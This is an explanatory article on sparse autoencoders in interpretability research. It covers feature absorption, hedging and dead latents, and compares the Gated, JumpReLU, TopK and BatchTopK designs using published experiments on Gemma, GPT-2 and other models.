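# Newer sparse autoencoder designs and the problem of unclean features

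## Sparse autoencoders and three ways their features go wrong

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those signals into features that a person can interpret. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, such as text in French, a line of HTML or a word that begins with S. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. They don't need labelled examples and can learn millions of features.

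The entries are often less clean than they look. One that seems to mark a single concept may miss cases of it or carry traces of another concept, and some entries do nothing at all. Since 2024, researchers have proposed new designs, some to address these faults and others to make reconstruction more accurate. All of them are based on the same simple original design, which is the easiest place to understand the faults.

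### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector of numbers called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this research, the vector has 2,304 entries. Most of the work uses activations from the residual stream, the running sum that every layer takes as input and adds to.

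Reading concepts off the individual entries mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory. In the usual model, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of 2,304 dimensions has at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, so if the network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. The overlap causes interference, where a readout along one feature's direction also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present.

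Sparsity keeps the interference tolerable, since any one input involves only a few features. The smallest example in the survey puts two features into a single dimension, which works if they point in opposite directions. A linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A readout that cuts off negative values does far better. It treats a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second, and it goes wrong only when both are present. As the features become rarer, they appear together less often, and the unexplained share of the variance falls toward zero.

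Sparse autoencoders assume that a trained language model's activations decompose this way, but nobody has a list of the model's true features to check this against.

### The ReLU autoencoder

The autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It maps an activation *a* to a much longer vector *z* and then rebuilds *a* from *z*, under pressure to keep most of *z* at zero:

z = ReLU(E(a − c) + b)

â = Dz + c

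Each entry of *z* is a latent. The encoder matrix E has one row per latent, which determines when the latent fires. The decoder matrix D has one column per latent, which is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Training also sets two offsets, the encoder bias *b* and the decoder bias *c*. The decoder bias is added to every reconstruction. The ReLU function keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a latent fires only if the activation lies far enough along its encoder direction.

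From here on, "feature" means a direction that the model itself supposedly uses to represent a concept, and a latent is an attempt to capture such a direction.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latents' activations. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could spread every model activation over the whole dictionary, and nothing would push a latent toward a single concept.

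The penalty applies to the size of an activation as well as to whether the latent fires, so activations come out too small. Researchers call this shrinkage. Suppose a latent's direction has length one and its correct activation is *s*. Minimising (s − z)² + λz gives z = s − λ/2, which is slightly below the correct value on every input.

A sparse autoencoder's width is the number of latents in its dictionary, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. A lower L0 means a sparser description but usually worse reconstruction, so developers compare designs by plotting reconstruction quality against L0. The best reconstruction a design reaches at each L0 forms its sparsity–fidelity frontier. A design with a better frontier reconstructs activations equally well with fewer active latents, but it can be further from having one latent per concept.

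### Absorption: a general latent with holes in it

Suppose a parent feature, "starts with S", is present on 30% of inputs, and a child feature, the word "short", is present on 10%. The child appears only together with the parent, because "short" starts with S. A dictionary with a clean latent for each feature activates the two latents at those same rates, so its expected L0 is 0.4.

In a modified dictionary, the child latent writes both "short" and "starts with S", and the parent latent stays inactive whenever the child is active.

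| Input | Probability | Active in the clean dictionary | Active in the altered dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.7 | none | none |
| Parent alone | 0.2 | parent latent | parent latent |
| Parent and child | 0.1 | both latents | child latent |
| **Expected L0** | | **0.4** | **0.3** |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. The altered one is sparser, so it has a lower training loss and a better position on the frontier. However, its parent latent now fires on words that start with S, except "short".

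Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this fault feature absorption and proved that it lowers the loss. Their proof uses a parameter δ that runs from 0 for the clean solution to 1 for the absorbed one. The parent latent's encoder detects the parent direction minus δ times the child direction, and the child latent's decoder outputs the child direction plus δ times the parent direction. When both features are present, the parent latent fires at strength 1 − δ and the child latent supplies the missing δ, so the reconstruction is exact for every δ. The expected L1 penalty is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀, where p₁₁ is the probability of parent and child together and p₁₀ that of the parent alone. With the numbers above, it falls linearly from 0.4 to 0.3. L0 drops only at δ = 1, where the parent latent stops firing when the child is present, but the L1 penalty gives training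 a gradient toward absorption at every step before that.

The proof doesn't constrain the length of the decoder directions, but many training recipes fix it at one. With that constraint, the combined direction has to fire at √2 instead of 1, so the expected sparsity penalty is 0.2 + 0.1 × √2, or about 0.34, which is still lower than 0.4.

Small trained autoencoders behave as the algebra predicts. Chanin and colleagues built activations from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an autoencoder with four latents. When the features were independent, it recovered all four. They then made one feature (the child) appear only when another (the parent) was present. The parent latent stopped firing when the child was present, and the child latent came to include the parent's direction. The autoencoder still recovered the two independent features. When the parent's strength varied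 between inputs, absorption was partial, and the parent latent still fired alongside the child, but only weakly, as a small correction. The same pattern appeared when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time.

Removing the L1 penalty does not prevent absorption either. In a larger toy model of twelve features, the group trained BatchTopK, a later design that has no L1 term and instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch. Absorption still appeared, since using one fewer latent on one input lets the autoencoder use another to reconstruct something else. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) supports this result with a theorem that when concepts form a hierarchy, absorbed patterns are always achievable and training can settle on them. In its example, one unit responds only to border collies and another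 to the three remaining dog breeds.

#### The first-letter study

Chanin and colleagues used spelling to look for absorption in real language models because the answers are easy to check. Each prompt lists a few words with their first letters, followed by a final word whose first letter the model must supply. They took the residual stream activation at the position of that final word and trained a linear probe for each letter of the alphabet. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property directly from the activations, and here it measures how much first-letter information they contain. They then found the latent that best matched each probe and compared the two on held-out words.

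Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for that model, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. No autoencoder matched the probes. Those with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall. When the "S" latent fired, the word started with S, but it missed many S-words. At a high L0, the latent fired on most S-words but also on many other words. Precision and recall were best balanced at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. These figures are averages over the alphabet, and the best L0 varied by letter.

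One example of low recall comes from a layer-3 autoencoder with an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81. But it doesn't fire on the word "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and its spelling variants, fires instead. That latent's decoder direction is only weakly aligned with the probe for S (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's), but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the "S" direction as the main latent would have. Switching off latent 1085 weakened the model's preference for the answer S far more than switching off any other latent. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "S" direction from latent 1085 before repeating the test, so the model had been relying on spelling information contained in a latent for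 one particular word.

To count such cases, they defined an absorption rate. They start with the words whose first letter the probe identifies correctly, then select those on which none of the main latents for that letter activate. For these words, they switch latents off one at a time. A word counts as absorbed if one latent outside the main ones affects the model's answer clearly more than any other, and if that latent's direction aligns at least slightly with the probe. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

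An ordinary split does not count as absorption. Some autoencoders had one latent for words with a capital L and another for words with a lowercase l, and a person can easily combine the two. The procedure therefore treats such latents together as the main latents.

The group found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Within Gemma Scope, the absorption rate rose as width increased and as L0 fell. Both trends fit the derivation. A wider dictionary has more room for narrow latents such as "short", which can take over part of a general latent's role, and stronger sparsity pressure increases the benefit of each takeover. Raising L0 relieves that pressure but makes the latents less precise, so no combination of width and L0 gave a clean detector.

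The measure is deliberately strict and probably undercounts absorption. It ignores partial absorption and cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction. SAEBench, a later benchmark suite, uses a modified score that also counts partial absorption. The original measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has already copied the spelling information to a later token, so switching off latents at the word no longer changes the answer. A bigger limitation is that all the evidence from real models comes from spelling, where the hierarchy between a letter and its words is unusually strict. The toy results with imperfect co-occurrence suggest that looser hierarchies cause a milder form of the fault. The study did not measure how common this milder form is for concepts such as deception or bias, where hidden gaps in a detector would matter most.

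### Hedging: a latent that carries part of its neighbour

Absorption can occur only if the dictionary has a latent for each of the two features. If it has room for only one of them, a different fault appears, and sparsity contributes little to it.

Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 when feature A is present and not otherwise, and feature B has no latent. Ideally the latent would write only A and leave B to the reconstruction error, but minimising squared error can mix some of B into the latent. On inputs without A, only the decoder bias can contribute to reconstructing B. The constant that minimises squared error is the average, so the bias includes B's direction scaled by P(B|not A). On inputs with A, the bias and the latent together should supply B's direction scaled by P(B|A). The latent therefore includes B's direction scaled by the difference, P(B|A) − P(B|not A).

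Suppose B is present on 40% of inputs with A and on 10% of inputs without it. The bias contributes 0.1 of B and A's latent contributes 0.3, so the reconstruction includes 0.4 of B whenever A appears, although the true amount is always 0 or 1. The reconstruction is 0.6 too low when B is present and 0.4 too high when B is absent, so the expected squared error in B's direction on these inputs is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. With the same bias, a clean latent would leave the reconstruction 0.9 too low when B is present and 0.1 too high when B is absent, for an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.33. The mixed latent has the lower error because squaring gives large misses more weight.

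If the two probabilities are swapped, the latent takes −0.3 of B and the bias takes 0.4. A latent for A then pushes the reconstruction away from B every time it fires. The difference between the probabilities is zero, and the latent clean, only when A and B are statistically independent, which real concepts rarely are.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this fault and tested it with single-latent autoencoders on two-feature data. When the features were independent, the latent represented only one of them, and the decoder bias contained 0.2 of the other, exactly its probability of firing. They then made the second feature a child of the first, so that it fired 20% of the times the parent did and never without it. The latent now included the child at about a quarter of the parent's weight, rather than the fifth calculated above. That calculation holds the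 latent's strength fixed, whereas a trained encoder also responds to the child and so activates the latent more strongly when both features are present. For an autoencoder without biases whose encoder and decoder share a single direction, error is lowest when the child's weight is about 0.24 of the parent's.

A stronger sparsity penalty fixes only one version of this problem. If A and B are mildly positively correlated, a latent that mixes in some of B also fires on inputs with B alone. The penalty discourages those extra firings, and in the experiments a strong enough penalty removed the mixture. Raising the penalty changed nothing when B was a child feature that never appears alone, or when the latent contained a negative share of B, because neither kind of mixing causes extra firings. Adding a second latent removed the mixture for both the correlated and the anti-correlated pair.

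#### Hedging in language models

Without a list of true features, nobody can check directly whether a latent in a language-model autoencoder contains pieces of other features. Chanin and colleagues tested this indirectly, reasoning that if old latents carry pieces of features that lack their own latents, adding latents for those features should remove the pieces from the old ones. They trained an autoencoder on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents and trained it on another 250 million. As a control, they gave a copy the same training without the new latents. They then measured how far the old decoder directions had shifted along the directions of the new latents, and subtracted the shift along random directions. The result is the hedging degree. They measured the decoder because absorption would alter only the parent's encoder.

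In autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree fell steeply as width increased but never reached zero. It was far higher at 4,096 latents and below than at larger widths. L0 and the choice of layer had much less effect. BatchTopK autoencoders showed more hedging than those with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty removes some of the mixing between positively correlated features.

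The steep fall is partly due to the score being an average over all the old latents. The score would drop with width even if every new latent disturbed the same number of old ones, because 64 new latents are half of a dictionary of 128 but about a thousandth of one of 65,536. The random baseline is also lenient, because trained directions tend to lie where the activations vary most and so overlap with each other more than random directions would. The experiment shows the kind of movement that hedging predicts, but it doesn't measure how impure a given latent is.

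In one example, the group added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and after further training it responded to CSS stylesheet files in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new direction was one for "rel", the HTML attribute used mainly to link those stylesheets. It had apparently been representing part of "stylesheet" because the original dictionary had no separate latent for it.

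Even very wide autoencoders seem to miss features, and almost every concept in language correlates with another. Chanin and colleagues therefore conclude that hedging is normal in language-model autoencoders. They suspect it is one reason latents do worse than simple supervised methods at detecting concepts and steering models. The premises are plausible, but the researchers' measurements do not test whether hedging contributes to the worse performance.

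### Dead latents

Some latents never fire on any input, and training makes this hard to reverse. Gradient descent adjusts a latent's weights according to how a small change in them would affect the loss. The ReLU is flat below zero, so if a latent's value before the ReLU is negative on every input, small changes to its weights have no effect. The gradient is zero, and the weights don't change. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes how this happens in the L1 autoencoder, where the encoder fails to activate some latents and their values stay negative, leaving no gradient to reactivate them.

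Dead latents are harmful only because they reduce a dictionary's capacity. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) point out in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70% of them dead can represent at most 9,600 concepts. The live latents have to cover the rest. Such a dictionary should also hedge more, by the argument of the previous section, because its effective width is less than a third of its nominal width.

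Death rates vary widely between models. With identical settings, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They trace most of the difference to the average activation. In some models, a few dimensions hold large, nearly constant values on every input. Suppose one dimension always sits near 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent whose random initial weight on that dimension is +0.01 starts about 10 above zero and fires on every input. If the weight is −0.01, the latent starts about 10 below zero, where no ordinary input can activate it, so it is dead before training begins.

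They measure the severity of the problem by γ, the length of the mean activation divided by the size of the variation around it. For 100,000 test inputs, the expected share of latents that start out below zero on every input is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At γ = 1, that is about one latent in 100,000. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it is 39%. The share cannot exceed half, because about half of the random directions point toward the mean activation.

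TopK autoencoders keep only the k strongest latents on each input and set the rest to zero. This adds a second cause of dead latents, because a latent can be positive on many inputs and still never rank among the top k. With k = 64, 8,192 latents and γ = 15, the corresponding formula gives about 98% dead latents at the start of training. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.82 for the first cause and 0.89 for the second.

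Dead latents can revive during training, but those with negative pre-activations do so only after the decoder bias has absorbed the mean, which takes very long when γ is high. TopK introduced an auxiliary loss, an extra training term that sends gradient to dead latents. It speeds up recovery for latents that are dead because they fall outside the top k, but does little for those with negative pre-activations. Subtracting the mean from the activations beforehand works much better. This cut dead latents at the start of training from 83% to almost none on ESM3, a protein model, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3.

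For language models the picture is milder. Simon and colleagues could train a TopK autoencoder without dead latents for every language model in their collection. Trouble returns when settings become extreme. *Explanations that Transfer* reports counts for *Explanations that Transfer* (2026)

One set of autoencoders split up text embeddings for medical search. On Gemini embeddings, with a width of 9,216, 29% of latents were dead when 64 could fire at a time, 14% at 128 and 4% at 256. An auxiliary loss reduced the 29% to 0.4%.

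*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, finds more dead latents at low L0 even with the auxiliary loss. Many of these latents fire occasionally, but far less often than the cut-off for counting as alive, so the number of dead latents depends partly on the cut-off the experimenter chooses.

Overlap between features may also matter. Chaudhry and colleagues generated data from feature directions with a large shared component, and TopK lost over 95% of its dictionary at typical sparsity levels. Their own design, which adds a second penalty to stabilise training, still lost about 41%. However, they ran every design without an auxiliary loss, which TopK normally uses to protect against this problem.

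### Remedies that conflict

The three faults have separate causes. Absorption comes from sparsity pressure and occurs even when every feature has a latent. Hedging comes from the reconstruction loss when the dictionary is too narrow to give every feature a latent. Latents die when they receive no gradient, which can happen before sparsity pressure or the reconstruction loss has affected them.

A wider dictionary reduces hedging by giving more features their own latent, but it also adds the narrow latents that absorb general ones. A narrower dictionary reduces absorption but increases hedging. Changing the sparsity also involves a tradeoff, since a lower L0 encourages absorption and tends to kill more latents, while a higher one reduces precision, as the first-letter study found.

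Absorption and hedging distort latents differently. When a parent latent is affected by absorption, its decoder still points at the parent feature, but its encoder subtracts the child feature. A hedged latent instead adds the child to the parent, in roughly the same mixture in both the encoder and the decoder. Because the encoder errors have opposite signs, they can partly cancel. Chanin and colleagues use this in a reweighted version of the Matryoshka autoencoder, a nested design that other researchers had built to reduce absorption.

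## Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK: new activation functions

The first new designs of 2024 kept the two-layer network but changed the rule for when a latent fires. They were mainly meant to reduce shrinkage, the bias toward small activations caused by the L1 penalty. Shrinkage makes every reconstruction less accurate, and in the old design the only way to recover that accuracy was to lower the penalty, which let more latents fire.

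### Shrinkage in a single latent

As explained in the background section, the L1 penalty lowers a latent's activation from its correct value *s* to *s* − λ/2. If *s* and λ are both 1, the activation becomes 1/2. The correct activation would give a loss of 1, all from the penalty, while 1/2 gives a loss of 0.75, with 0.25 from reconstruction error and 0.5 from the penalty. The reconstruction is then half as strong as the input, although the latent could reconstruct the input perfectly.

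Scaling the activations back up afterwards leaves a second problem. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) illustrates it with a noisy feature that is present on half of all inputs. When the feature is present, the encoder's reading along its direction has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. When it is absent, interference from other features gives the reading a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

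A ReLU with its cut-off at 0 gives the feature's strength correctly but fires on half of the inputs that lack the feature. Raising the cut-off to 1 reduces false alarms to about 16%. However, a ReLU outputs the distance from its cut-off, so a typical reading of 2 now comes out as 1. Doubling the output restores the average but also doubles the scatter, so a reading of 2.5 comes out as 3. A better rule would set every reading below 1 to 0 and leave the rest unchanged. It would have the same false-alarm rate and miss only about 2% of the true cases. All four designs in this section use some version of this rule.

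### Gated encoders

The gated autoencoder uses one calculation to decide whether a latent fires and another to decide how strongly. For a latent with encoder direction *e*, let u = e·(a − c), where *a* is the activation and *c* the decoder bias, as before. The latent then has two readings:

gate: π = u + g

magnitude: m = ReLU(ρu + h)

The latent's activation is *m* if π is positive and zero otherwise. The biases *g* and *h* are separate, and ρ is a positive scale. Both readings use the same direction *e*, which is called weight tying, so the gate adds only two numbers per latent to the original design. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried two independent directions, which performed slightly worse despite the extra parameters.

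The gate is a step function and so has no useful gradient. Training gets around this with a three-part loss:

‖a − â‖² + λ(ReLU(π₁) + ReLU(π₂) + …) + ‖a − â_gate‖²

The L1 penalty applies only to the gate readings, which can shrink without harm because only the sign of π affects the output. The last term penalizes errors in â_gate, a reconstruction of the input from the positive gate readings, so that gates open for latents that help to rebuild the input. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which keeps the shrunken gate readings from influencing the dictionary. Unfreezing that copy reduced performance. The extra reconstruction increases the compute for each training step by about 50%.

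A short rearrangement shows that the tied encoder is simpler than it looks. The gate opens when u + g > 0. Multiplying by ρ and adding *h* to both sides turns this condition into ρu + h > h − ρg. Write *v* for the magnitude reading before its ReLU, v = ρu + h, and θ for h − ρg. The latent then outputs *v* if *v* exceeds θ and zero if it doesn't. (If θ happens to be negative, the rule reduces to an ordinary ReLU.) This is a single encoder with an activation function called JumpReLU:

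JumpReLU_θ(v) = v if v > θ, otherwise 0

### JumpReLU: learning the threshold directly

If a gated encoder amounts to a threshold per latent, training could adjust the thresholds themselves and drop the gate. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, did this, and replaced the L1 penalty with a charge of λ for each active latent:

‖a − â‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

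For a single latent with a direction of length one and a correct activation *s*, a penalty on the number of active latents adds λ to the loss if the latent fires, while staying silent adds *s*² in reconstruction error. The loss is therefore lowest when the latent fires at full strength whenever *s* exceeds √λ. Under the L1 penalty, the loss is lowest when the latent fires at strength *s* − λ/2 whenever *s* exceeds λ/2. Penalizing the number of active latents thus avoids the λ/2 shrinkage that L1 causes.

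The count had been hard to train on because it moves in jumps. A tiny change in a threshold almost never switches a latent on or off for a given input, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over all inputs does change smoothly, though, because some inputs always have readings close to the threshold. Its slope with respect to θ is

(I − λ) × p(θ)

where p(θ) is the density of readings at the threshold and *I* is the average increase in squared error from dropping an activation of that size. If dropping a borderline activation costs less than λ, the slope is negative and training raises the threshold. If it costs more, the threshold comes down.

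The group estimated this slope from a batch using a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an invented derivative for one that is zero or undefined. The invented derivative is nonzero only in a narrow window around the threshold, so the estimator uses the inputs that land there to approximate the density. If the window is too narrow, it catches few inputs and the estimates are noisy; if it is too wide, they are biased. A width of 0.001 worked well on activations scaled to a mean square of 1. The penalty changes only the thresholds, and every other parameter is trained on the reconstruction error alone.

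### TopK and BatchTopK: setting the number of active latents

A more direct way to control sparsity is to fix the count. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, revived a design from 2013 that computes every latent's reading, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(E(a − c))

The main loss in a TopK autoencoder is the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty, so nothing pushes the surviving activations toward zero. L0 equals *k* by construction, whereas developers who use a penalty have to train with several values of λ to find one that gives the L0 they want.

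Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested trained autoencoders for shrinkage by holding the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searching for activation values that reconstructed the input better. The better values were larger on average than the original ones in ReLU autoencoders but not in TopK autoencoders, where the corrections were also smaller.

The fixed count is also a weakness, because a token in a dense passage of legal text probably involves more features than the marker at the start of a document. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) apply the limit to a whole batch. They keep the *n* × *k* largest activations across *n* inputs, regardless of which inputs they belong to. With their batch size of 4,096 and *k* = 32, they keep 131,072 activations per batch. In one trained autoencoder, some inputs activated a single latent and others more than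 80. Many of the low counts came from the start-of-document marker, which carries little information.

If the batch-wide limit still applied after training, an input's latents would depend on the other inputs in its batch. To avoid this, Bussmann and colleagues average the smallest surviving activation over many batches and use the result as a fixed threshold. A trained BatchTopK autoencoder is therefore a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold for all its latents.

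| Design | A latent fires if | Strength when it fires | What controls sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | its reading is above 0 | the reading, shrunk by training | L1 penalty on activations |
| Gated | its gate reading is above 0 | a separate magnitude reading | L1 penalty on gate readings |
| JumpReLU | its reading is above its own threshold | the reading | penalty on the number of active latents |
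| TopK | its reading is among the *k* largest on that input | the reading | *k* |
| BatchTopK | its reading is among the *n* × *k* largest in the batch | the reading | *k*, as an average |

### How much reconstruction improved

The gated design has the clearest gain, because it was compared only with the ReLU original. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained both on activations from a one-layer language model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Because each training step takes more compute with the gated design, they gave the ReLU autoencoders 50% more latents to compensate. They measured fidelity by loss recovered, which scores how well the model still predicts text when the reconstructions replace its activations. The score is 100% if the predictions are as good as before and 0% if they are as bad as when zeros replace the activations.

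At layer 20 of Gemma-7B's residual stream, a gated autoencoder with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 12.3 recovered 97.1% of the loss. A ReLU autoencoder with 196,608 latents needed an L0 of 27.8 to recover the same share. The ReLU autoencoder's reconstructions were also too small, at about 88% of the ideal scale, while the gated autoencoder's were within half a percent of it. The gated design did better at every site in Pythia-2.8B and at all but one of the residual-stream and MLP sites in Gemma-7B. At many of these sites it needed half as many active latents.

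In that example, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.54 to 3.03 even though recovery was 97.1%. Recovery is measured against zeroing the whole layer, which harms predictions so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues make the same point about their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

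Correcting shrinkage accounts for only a small part of the gated autoencoder's improvement over the ReLU autoencoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a trained ReLU autoencoder and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. Its reconstructions were no longer too small, but most of the performance gap between the two designs remained. They concluded that gated training finds better encoder and decoder directions.

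Their own follow-up suggests that gated and ReLU autoencoders differ only modestly in the decoder, which holds the dictionary. They discarded both encoders and let a search algorithm choose the active latents for each input. The best gated dictionary then beat the best ReLU dictionary only marginally. The improvement therefore seems to come more from choosing latents better than from having better latents. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a new activation function will produce purer features.

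On GPT-2 small, with 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed better than ReLU and about as well as the gated design. When Gao and colleagues used 131,072 latents and measured the effect on the model's predictions, TopK did better than both. Its advantage over ReLU also grew as the dictionary got wider.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues then compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. They trained each autoencoder on 8 billion tokens, covering three layers and three kinds of activation. At any given L0, JumpReLU disturbed the model's predictions less than the gated design did, and as little as TopK or slightly less. The group calls it a mild improvement. JumpReLU also takes less computation, since it avoids both the gated design's second reconstruction and TopK's partial sorting of the readings.

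BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 small at every sparsity level tested. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every level, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at *k* = 16 and did worse at 32 and 64. Bussmann and colleagues trained three JumpReLU autoencoders per model and could match their L0 only approximately.

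Each new design ranked at or near the top in its own developers' comparison. The improvement over the L1-penalised ReLU is large in the gated and TopK studies, the two that measured it. The differences among the newer designs are small and vary with the model and the measure.

### Ratings by people and by language models

Better reconstruction could have come with latents that nobody can interpret, so two of the groups asked people to judge samples. In the gated study, twelve rater slots, five for Pythia-2.8B and seven for Gemma-7B, covered 342 latents. Without knowing which design each latent came from, raters answered yes (2 points), maybe (1) or no (0) to whether it had an explanation. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude only that the gated latents are at least comparable in interpretability.

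In the JumpReLU study, five raters judged 405 latents from 81 autoencoders and gave similar ratings to JumpReLU, gated and TopK latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also ran an automated test, in which Google's Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent from examples and then used it to predict the latent's activations on the same texts. Predictions for JumpReLU latents correlated slightly better with the real activations than those for gated latents, but the variation within each design was large. Latents from an untrained autoencoder scored much lower, though still above zero.

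For TopK, Gao and colleagues used a cheaper automatic method that explains a latent by a set of short token patterns with wildcards. The patterns matched over 1.5 times as large a share of the texts on which the latent fired as they did for ReLU autoencoders of the same width and similar L0, and their precision stayed above 0.9 times the ReLU figure. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious weak activations. But they also report that a large fraction of the random activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single concept well. Bussmann and colleagues collected no ratings for BatchTopK but expect it to resemble TopK.

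JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders both have a few latents that fire on more than 10% of all tokens, which the gated design mostly avoids. These latents tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 of 131,072 latents, but they account for a disproportionate share of the activity, since 70 such latents would make up at least seven of the active latents on an average input.

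None of these ratings tests for absorption or hedging, because raters see examples on which a latent fires. A latent for words beginning with S looks clear from such examples, even if it never fires on "short".

### Dead latents and the auxiliary loss

Keeping only the *k* largest activations can leave many latents permanently inactive, or "dead". In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90% of latents died without preventive measures. They initialized each latent's encoder direction to match its decoder direction, so the latent begins by detecting the same thing it writes. They also added an auxiliary loss, often called AuxK, to keep latents from dying.

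The auxiliary loss trains dead latents to predict the error left by the ordinary reconstruction, r = a − â. It selects the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, usually 512 of them, and decodes their activations into a prediction r̂ of that error. It then adds ‖r − r̂‖², multiplied by a small factor such as 1/32, to the training loss. Because dead latents compete only with each other in this selection, some of them receive gradient, which pushes them to represent the parts of the activation that the live latents miss.

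With both measures in place, only 7% of the latents were dead in the autoencoder with 16 million latents. The 90% and 7% figures come from different autoencoders, so the difference between them doesn't show exactly how much the measures helped. In other groups' work, the auxiliary loss removed nearly all dead latents in the medical-search autoencoders described earlier, and *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) reports that it stopped the number of dead latents from growing during training.

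BatchTopK uses the auxiliary loss unchanged. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to transcoders, relatives of the autoencoder that predict a model component's output, by selecting from the dead latents of all layers together.

The auxiliary loss acts only on latents that have already died. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) adds a similar term for latents that still fire, but too rarely. The auxiliary loss doesn't always work even on dead latents, as *SynthSAEBench* showed in tests on artificial data at low L0. The benchmark's developers suspect that training gets stuck in poor solutions at low L0.

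#### Why the gated and TopK studies disagree

Gao and colleagues present dead latents as a largely solved problem. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had called them unpredictable a few weeks earlier, and their results for Gemma-7B support this. At layer 20, two ReLU autoencoders with the same learning rate and nearly the same penalty had 0.1% and 64% dead latents. Most gated autoencoders did better, but at layer 27 between 66% and 71% of their residual-stream latents were dead, as were about 95% of their MLP-output latents.

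| | Gated study | TopK study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 and smaller relatives |
| Activations | several sites and depths | residual stream, one layer late in the model |
| Preparation | loss rescaled in some runs | each activation centred and scaled to length one |
| Remedy | resampling | matched starting directions, auxiliary loss |
| Dead latents | from under 1% to about 96% among gated runs on Gemma-7B | 7% at 16 million latents |

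Resampling, the older remedy, periodically reinitializes the weights of latents that almost never fire. This interrupts training, and a reinitialized latent can die again, whereas the auxiliary loss works continuously.

Besides the remedy, the choice of layer and the preparation of its activations probably also affect how many latents die. Both designs in the gated study lost most of their latents at layer 27 but few at some other sites. This fits Simon and colleagues' later finding that death rates depend on the average activation, which varies by model and layer. Gao and colleagues chose a single layer and prepared its activations more thoroughly.

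On Gemma-7B, the ReLU autoencoders also trained at higher learning rates (0.00075 or 0.001) than the gated ones (0.0003). Gao and colleagues mention that lower rates seemed to reduce dead latents, so some of the gated design's advantage over ReLU may come from the learning rate. The frontier comparison is not very informative at layer 6 of the residual stream, where no ReLU autoencoder kept more than 39% of its latents alive.

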